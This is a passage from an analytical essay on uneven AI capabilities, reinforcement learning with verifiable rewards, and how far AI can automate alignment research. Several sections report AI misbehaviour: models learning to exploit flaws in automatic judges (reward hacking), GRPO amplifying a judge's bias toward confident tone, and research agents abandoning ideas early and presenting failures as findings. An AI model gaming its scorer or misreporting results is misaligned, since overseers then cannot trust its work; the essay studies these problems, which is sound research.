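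That condition matters a lot here because none of Zhu's twelve benchmarks is designed to test long-term planning against people or systems that react. They cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions, and office or computer work. A strong general factor among them shows that those abilities rise together, but not that strategic reasoning rises with them.

### How abilities can correlate when the gaps are large

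Suppose three models score 130, 140 and 150 at coding and 40, 50 and 60 at strategic reasoning, on a scale where a skilled professional scores 100. Each model is very uneven, scoring 90 points higher at coding than at strategic reasoning. Yet the correlation between the two abilities is 1, and a model's score on one test is enough to work out its score on the other. Correlation compares each score with the average for the same test, so it ignores any gap that all the models share.

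This helps to explain why Karpathy, who called AI "jagged", thought that abilities go together more closely in people than in AI, even though the general factor is usually stronger in AI models. He was struck by failures where a model's level at one task did not match its level at others. A model's coding score is a good guide to how it ranks among models in mathematics, but a much poorer guide to whether it matches people at other kinds of work.

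Even with a strong general factor, models at the same general level can also differ in specific abilities. Suppose the factor explains 75% of the variance in coding scores. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the remaining 25% has half the standard deviation of the full scores (√0.25 = 0.5). If coding scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a model will typically score about 10 points above or below what its general level predicts. For a system near the edge of the band, a 10-point difference could determine whether it falls inside or outside.

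Correlations are also higher when the models come from different years. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so the newer ones win nearly everywhere. To see how much this matters, treat each score as a general part plus a separate part for each test. Suppose that across several years of models the general part has a variance of 300 and each separate part has a variance of 100. Two tests then correlate at

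300 / (300 + 100) = 0.75.

Among models released in the same month, the general part might have a variance of only 50, while each separate part still has a variance of 100. The correlation then falls to 50 / 150, or about 0.33, although none of the models has become more uneven.

Real data show a smaller drop. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. In both analyses, one factor still dominates after the adjustment.

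Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the older benchmarks, which left little real variation to analyse.

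### What a single number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after removing the general component. That component captures only about half of the variation in its data, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied than Zhu's and include games, vision and computer use. Many scores were also missing and had to be estimated.

The second component is only borderline significant, but it is interpretable. Models score high on it if they are good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored high, which explains the component's name, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored low.

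This is direct evidence that models can differ in more than overall level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also accepts that one model may be better at coding while another is better at understanding images, although the index's single score predicts most results well. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields in *Domain-specific ECI*. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, so it leans towards mathematics compared with other models. The indices don't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than in other fields, because the method puts every field on the same scale as the general index.

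Zhu also tested the single number by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a model's average on the others explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. This small gain suggests that the scores contain more than one dimension, but the average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

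Krakauer's results suggest what the extra dimensions might be. After he removed the general component, results on competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together (a correlation of 0.59), as did results on school mathematics and short coding tasks (0.53). He calls the first group reasoning and the second execution. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, largely because of how the calculation works. When five tests contribute almost equally to the general component, the remainders must roughly cancel out, which alone produces an average of about −0.25. Only the pattern of which tests still rise together is informative, and it partly changed from one period to the next.

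Epoch's analysis describes two possible explanations for why the general component is so large. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want everything and developers pay for it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

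An interval describes the band well in the deep world, where systems are confined to a curve. In the contingent world, systems stay near a curve only because companies choose similar goals, so a developer with other priorities could build one far from it. Epoch sees the Claude pattern as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but it is also compatible with skills spreading widely from one task to another.

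Epoch proposes testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, and checking whether the results still correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

### How quickly weaknesses close

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is the clearest recent case of a weakness shrinking fast. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best leading model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in late July. On 3 September, less than six months after the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

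On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different set-up, which included features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it plays. Much of the remaining weakness therefore disappeared when the software around the model changed. The second score is not evidence of the speed of progress, because the model was the same.

Gemini made a similar jump on an older test, ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, which raised Gemini's visual reasoning from about one standard deviation below the human average to about half a standard deviation above it.

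These cases may not be typical. Epoch suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them. A well-known failure also gives developers a clear target, so they may fix the most-measured weaknesses faster than the rest. Automatic scoring probably helps too, because developers can train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Abilities without a good test may improve more slowly, or improve without anyone noticing.

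Some people think jaggedness will disappear. Morris and colleagues expect it to last, though they mention that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses. Either way, the fast gains on ARC-AGI-3 mean that a developer who relies on a weakness to keep a system below the upper edge would have to measure that weakness again for every new model and whenever the software around the model changes.

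### Is jaggedness only a comparison with people?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". If AI systems were the standard, people would look jagged, since they recognise objects effortlessly but struggle to multiply two eight-digit numbers. One could object that unevenness therefore reflects only the choice of standard and is not evidence of anything about AI itself.

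The objection is right about the size of the gaps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has natural units. The steps on Epoch's index, like those on an IQ scale, depend on assumptions in the statistical model, so a ten-point rise at the bottom need not represent the same gain as a ten-point rise at the top. Comparing each ability with human performance provides a unit, but the size of the gaps then depends on which people are chosen for the comparison.

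For the band, though, the useful comparison is often with people. People currently do the research that AI would have to take over, and they designed many of today's safeguards with human attackers in mind. It therefore matters whether a system can judge an experiment as well as a researcher, even if a more neutral measure would give the researcher's abilities no special status.

Some differences between systems also hold whatever scale is used to measure them. The coder at (9, 2) is better at coding and worse at strategy than a system at (5, 6), however much either axis is stretched or squeezed. Existing benchmarks show some reversals of this kind, such as between the Claude models and GPT-5, but most involve coding, mathematics and vision. To find out whether strong coders of the same generation differ much in strategic reasoning, researchers would have to test them on long tasks in which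 other agents react.

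## Why do capabilities rise fastest where answers can be checked?

A computer program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers use such programs to train models automatically, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No program can check in the same way whether a research plan is wise. This difference probably explains much of the gap between current systems' coding and planning abilities.

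### How RLVR works

Training starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). The training software compares each answer's mark with the others and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. It then moves on to the next question.

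The comparison produces a number called the advantage. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*,

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's mark, *m* is the group's average mark and *s* is the standard deviation of the marks. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula in this form.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average mark is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The table shows how these values change with the number of successes.

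| Successes out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes and rare failures a strong push. It also explains that every word in an answer gets the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore becomes more likely, along with the step that solved the problem.

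If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At 20%, the chance is about 83%. Developers therefore need many questions that the model sometimes gets right, and they can find or generate these far more easily in mathematics and programming than in most other fields.

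DeepSeek used this kind of training for its reasoning model R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an early version, R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked its answers, code and format. It reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full model, DeepSeek alternated RLVR with training on examples, including some from outside mathematics and coding. It used learned judgements of what people prefer only in the last stage.

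### Work that no program can check

The UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what still keeps AI from automating most intellectual work. Its October 2025 paper, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, lists hard-to-verify tasks first among the obstacles. When a task is easy to check, researchers can produce a robust reward signal and use it to improve the model further. The results of a strategic decision, by contrast, may take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any particular action. Other decisions depend on taste or intuition, which are hard to rate objectively.

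A model can attempt a mathematics problem eight times in a few minutes, but eight attempts at a two-year research agenda would take one research group sixteen years, or eight groups two years. The results would also be noisy. If a good agenda succeeds 30% of the time and a poor one 20%, researchers would need about 290 completed attempts at each to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards. If an attempt succeeded, they would still have to work out whether the choice of question, a gifted colleague or a lucky early experiment was responsible.

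Strategy adds a further problem because other people react. After a company tries a price cut, it can't go back and test a different price on competitors who haven't seen the first one.

AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect larger language models to be enough for human-level AI, so its list doesn't represent the whole field. Some of its examples are also out of date, because *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), the full report behind the article, describes systems as of September 2025. But the basic pattern has lasted. In METR's later tests, models were also stronger at coding than at judgement.

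### Does RLVR teach new abilities?

RLVR might teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it. It might also just make the model more reliable at problems that it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two by giving models many attempts. *Pass@1* is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt, and *pass@k* is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model's chance of solving a problem is *p*, its chance of at least one success is

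1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 11%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, while its pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already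 find.

With enough attempts, a model could reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a school mathematics test. The base model had answered 25 of these questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program must pass every test in a set.

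Liu and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, a method that trains a small model for much longer than usual and takes steps to keep its answers varied. They argued that base models overtake RLVR-trained ones only in fields where the base models were already well trained, and that RLVR can expand reasoning elsewhere.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with thousands of attempts at many of the questions. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. On a few kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts. By contrast, on a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts.

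Two papers from June 2026 suggest that the losses come from how developers usually apply RLVR. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it in 256. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so less likely to solve other problems. Late in one run, pass@1 on two mathematics tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

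When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 (the share of problems solved within 256 attempts) rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, so the researchers instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes that answer less likely. A model trained with a refined version of this method reached a pass@256 of 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics contest, against 53.3% for the base model. The difference is three problems out of 30, and the gain on the other three tests was at most 0.4 points.

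In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems at or just beyond the model's limit, showed it a teacher's solutions to about twenty of them, and then continued with RLVR. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model's solutions, unlike RLVR, extends what a model can solve.

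The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle position that RLVR sharpens abilities a model already has and may unlock new ones near the edge of its competence. The evidence so far fits that view, but these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly tested mathematics. Nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest commercial systems, whose base models outsiders usually can't use.

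Greater reliability may matter as much as new abilities in determining whether a system falls within the band. In a job with ten consecutive steps that nobody can check along the way, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time finishes correctly about two times in three, while one that manages 12% almost never does. RLVR could therefore make a system useful for alignment research, or too hard to manage, even if Yue and colleagues are right. If they are, evaluators could also get early warning of a dangerous ability by sampling the base model many times, before RLVR makes that ability reliable.

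### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

If RLVR improved only the skills it trained, models' coding and mathematics would keep getting further ahead of their other skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over better than models trained to imitate written solutions, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

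They then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in different ways. One version imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Another was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
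| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The RLVR model improved on all of these tests, although it had trained only on mathematics. The model trained by imitation got worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that RLVR changed the model less overall than imitation did, and that the words whose use changed most included connectives such as "But" and "So". This suggests that the RLVR model learned general habits of reasoning.

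The transfer was uneven, however. Averaged over four tests of each kind, the RLVR model gained about 26 percentage points in mathematics, 21 in other reasoning and 7.5 in tasks such as conversation and following instructions. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the result shows how RLVR can improve nearly everything and still widen the gaps. Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR may increase jaggedness because it pushes a model towards specific goals.

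The jump in planning is especially hard to interpret. The base score of 10.7% may be low partly because the model didn't give its answers in the expected form. Chen and colleagues found that this problem caused some apparent errors on mathematics tests, so part of the gain from RLVR may come from learning to present answers properly. The planning test also consists of puzzles about actions and their effects, which are very different from planning against people who react.

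### Rubrics and model judges

Developers want to use the same kind of training for work that no program can check. One approach is to write a rubric that splits a judgement into smaller questions, such as whether a research plan includes a control group, and have a language model score the answer on each. Another is to have a language model grade the whole answer. The model's score replaces the program's result, and the rest of the training stays the same.

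The training also reinforces the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model writes eight research plans of equal merit, and the judge gives six of them 7.0 out of 10 and the other two 7.1 because it slightly prefers their confident tone. The average is 7.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the advantages are +1.73 for the two confident plans and −0.58 for the rest, the same as when two answers out of eight are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces this tiny bias as strongly as it would reinforce correctness, and over thousands of questions the model will learn to sound confident.

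Models can learn to exploit flaws in whatever scores their answers, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming. In a 2023 experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models to score well with one automatic judge and used a larger judge as a proxy for the true quality of the answers. The larger judge's scores rose at first, then fell as the models learned to exploit the smaller one. Programs that check answers can have loopholes too, such as a test suite that misses a bug, but developers can usually fix a faulty test more easily than they can correct how a judge scores answers.

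A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but it can still reward the wrong thing. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's 182-page paper for Ethan Mollick would score well on a rubric that counted how many criticisms an author had answered. It is unknown whether Anthropic trained the model with such a rubric.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that reads a scientific paper and proposes an idea for further research. Three language models evaluated its ideas in the paper's case studies. These evaluations can show that other models rate its ideas highly, but somebody has to carry out the research to learn whether the ideas are good.

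METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that model judges may also be weakest where alignment research needs them most. In a list of open research problems, AISI's Alignment Project asks for a test of how well automatic judges assess research advice. AISI wants researchers to show that results on this test don't simply rise with progress from RLVR and greater computing power. If they did, the test would add little to what existing benchmarks measure.

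### One training method pushes towards both edges

Alignment researchers need software that runs experiments correctly, and a program can check much of that work. A program can also check whether an attack on other software succeeds, for example by testing whether the attack retrieves a hidden file. RLVR can therefore improve both research engineering and the discovery of security flaws. These improvements bring a system closer to the lower edge and, on any route to catastrophe that depends on hacking, to the upper edge too.

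Software and cybersecurity skills have risen together. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that between 2023 and 2025, models went from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks to over 40%, and from under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks to about 50%. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. These figures don't show that RLVR caused the gains, since models also grew larger and got better tools.

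A developer could leave security tasks out of training, but a model trained on programming might still get better at finding security flaws. Huan and colleagues' model gained 11 points in coding from training on mathematics alone, and finding security flaws is much closer to ordinary programming than contest mathematics is.

Strategic reasoning is harder to train this way, but developers may be able to make parts of it checkable. Yue and colleagues suggest moving from single questions to environments where a model takes many actions and observes the results. For example, a program that can't judge a business plan could still add up a simulated company's profits after a simulated year. Copies of the model could play the competitors, so that the plan is tested against their reactions. Reinforcement learning has worked this way before in games such as Go, where systems found better strategies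 than human players had.

This has two problems. If a simulated year contains a thousand decisions and one final score, GRPO gives every decision the same advantage, so training makes good and bad decisions more or less likely together. Training then needs many more attempts, or extra checks along the way. The second problem is that simulated customers and rivals may behave quite differently from real ones. AISI mentions a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run a real vending machine, and Claude failed to make a profit. A developer can't quickly repeat a real trial like that thousands of times.

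Better simulations would make less technical skills, like strategic reasoning, easier to check. A developer might train the imaginary coder at (9, 2) in these simulations simply to get a research assistant that can keep a long project on course, but a three-point rise in its strategy score would bring it to the upper edge of the range. How long strategic reasoning lags behind coding therefore depends partly on how quickly developers can build realistic simulations that are cheap to run.

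## Which capabilities does alignment research need?

A system reaches the lower edge of the range when it substantially speeds up alignment research. Today's uneven systems may already be past that edge if AI can provide the speedup by taking over only the parts it is good at. If AI has to do all of the research, whether a system reaches the edge depends on its weakest skill.

### The tasks in a research project

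A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method makes models more honest has to do at least seven kinds of task, which call for different capabilities.

| Task | In her project | Capabilities it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding that this method is worth months of work | Judgement about what matters, long-range planning |
| Designing experiments | Finding a test that separates honest models from ones that only sound honest | Causal reasoning, knowledge of earlier work |
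| Engineering | Writing the training code and preparing the data | Coding |
| Running and debugging | Finding out why the training crashed overnight | Coding, keeping track of time and money |
| Interpreting results | Deciding whether a small improvement is real | Statistics, a sense of how much evidence is enough |
| Conceptual argument | Working out what would count as a lie by a language model | Reasoning where no experiment gives the answer |
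| Communication | Writing a paper that colleagues can follow and check | Writing, knowing what readers need |

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company more finely, into over sixty tasks. It groups them by stage, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and rates how far AI automates each one. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request under a person's supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's own estimates, but the scale is useful because the same system can score 4 for debugging and 1 for choosing problems.

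OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch's list to classify what coding agents produce inside the company's research organisation. It reports that agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January, and that by August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. That doesn't prove agents plan badly, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. At Anthropic, the share of engineers' Claude use that went to designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10%, though planning a program is a narrower job than planning research.

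### Three kinds of work, sorted by how people check them

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they check whether some measurement improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. In normal science, they check ideas using experiments and mathematics, but can't judge the work by a single number. One of his examples is the discovery that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways. In conceptual research, people can only judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. He includes much of philosophy here, along with the parts of alignment research that identify new threats or assess approaches nobody can test yet.

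Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be checked, not how hard its ideas are. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

He expects AI to automate empirical alignment research before the conceptual kind. People have a good record of recognising good work in biology and physics, and alignment researchers can run experiments on AI models much faster than biologists can run theirs on cells. Once AI does this work as well as top human experts, it could run many experiments on ways of checking conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical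 arguments and test whether readers can find them with AI help. Methods that pass such tests could help automate conceptual research.

The argument is weakest where it moves from these tests to unsettled questions, because researchers can only plant mistakes they already understand. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder in fields without agreed answers, though he points out that philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true.

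Researchers also disagree about how much conceptual work has to come first. Carlsmith thinks that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do whatever conceptual work is needed to build an AI that matches top alignment researchers. If he is right about that, a system that does only empirical work could be useful enough to start with, and the lower edge of the range would require much less capability. Otherwise, developers would need AI help with conceptual research to build the AI meant to provide it.

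### Improving a score that people have chosen

Some recent systems are useful despite large gaps in their abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking. The copy then trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

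Each fault had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 would close half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

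The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for flattery, with the other seven faults in between. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a test that Claude had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had one try each and never saw a score, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. They add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

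A second experiment gave the most useful result for locating the lower edge of the range. The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let Claude choose its own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Claude didn't need much originality either, since 98% of its methods for flattery were versions of one published technique. Because a program could pick out the few attempts that worked, speed and persistence made up for ordinary ideas, as an additive rule would predict.

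However, people had already done the work that no program could check. They had chosen the ten faults and put together tests that measured them well. This mattered a lot, because when Claude had only one test to improve, its methods didn't carry over to others. The experiment therefore supports applying the additive rule to the search for a method, but not to alignment research as a whole.

Two earlier projects also had a measurable target. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures, such as political bias, with little human help. Anthropic reported that agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

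Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what an AI company would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's version had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for some 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix. Such a system needs a score to improve, so it cannot target faults that nobody has thought to measure.

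### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on research that had no score to improve. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review what it wrote. One question was how the "personas" of language models are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Each run had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and separate computing power for experiments.

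The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to ones they had started with themselves.

The reviewers rejected both papers anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It tried no new ones in the 110 hours it had left, and argued that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this a "huge leap" from a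 few failed attempts.

The agents already had plenty of criticism, so better criticism would not have been enough. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as human reviewers and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review rounds. But they listed the fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

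These papers' excellent engineering didn't make up for their weaknesses, which is what a weakest-link rule predicts. But a referee judges a paper as a whole and can reject one that contains something useful. The reviewers found a few minor results interesting, including evidence that training a model only on a misaligned *style* of answer doesn't make it misaligned more broadly. A human researcher could use that result.

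Two papers are also a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on the second question, although it found better data. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is weaker evidence about which skills are missing now.

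Judgement may be improving. According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step than a person had in 51% of cases in November 2025, and in 64% by April 2026. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst at abandoning a whole approach, which is a bigger decision than choosing the next step.

OpenAI's figures show the same dependence on people in everyday work. Its researchers often get agents to complete tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but in more than half of the successful cases over six months, someone had intervened at least once. That figure counts small clarifications as well as interventions that saved the task, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. Still, with intervention this common, an agent's success at a task is poor evidence that it could have done the task alone.

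### More code, few more releases

The largest body of evidence on how separate tasks combine comes from ordinary software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

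| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months.

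They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. In the CES formula for combining capabilities, this elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is −3, which means the weaker input limits the result more than in a harmonic mean but less than in a minimum. If AI output and human effort had equal weights, doubling the AI output would raise the result by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

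Some of the shrinkage may have other causes, such as developers putting more into each release or extra lines of code being worth little. Alignment research also differs from software development, since a researcher can learn from an experiment without releasing anything. Even so, Anthropic seems to have met a similar bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint there as Claude wrote more of the code.

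Anthropic compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Suppose engineering and debugging take half of a researcher's time and AI makes them ten times as fast. She would finish her work 1.8 times as fast. If AI did them instantly, she would finish at most twice as fast, because the other half of the work would remain. To double the pace of alignment research, an assistant therefore has to remove at least half of the hours people spend on it. AI's weakness at choosing problems limits how much it can help, but it still saves hours on code.

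### When people move to the tasks that remain

Amdahl's law doesn't account for what people could do with the time that automation saves them. In O-ring models of automation, such as the one by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, people shift to the tasks that machines haven't taken over and do those tasks better. Demirer and colleagues place that model among recent work on how automation spreads through chains of linked tasks.

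Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher's seven tasks multiply together as in Kremer's theory and that she does each one at a quality of 0.8. Her project then achieves 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of its possible value. Suppose also that her errors on a task are inversely proportional to the time she spends on it. If an AI takes over engineering and debugging at a quality of 0.95, she has 40% more time for each of the other five tasks, which raises her quality on them to about 0.86. The project then achieves about 42% of its possible value, twice as much as before.

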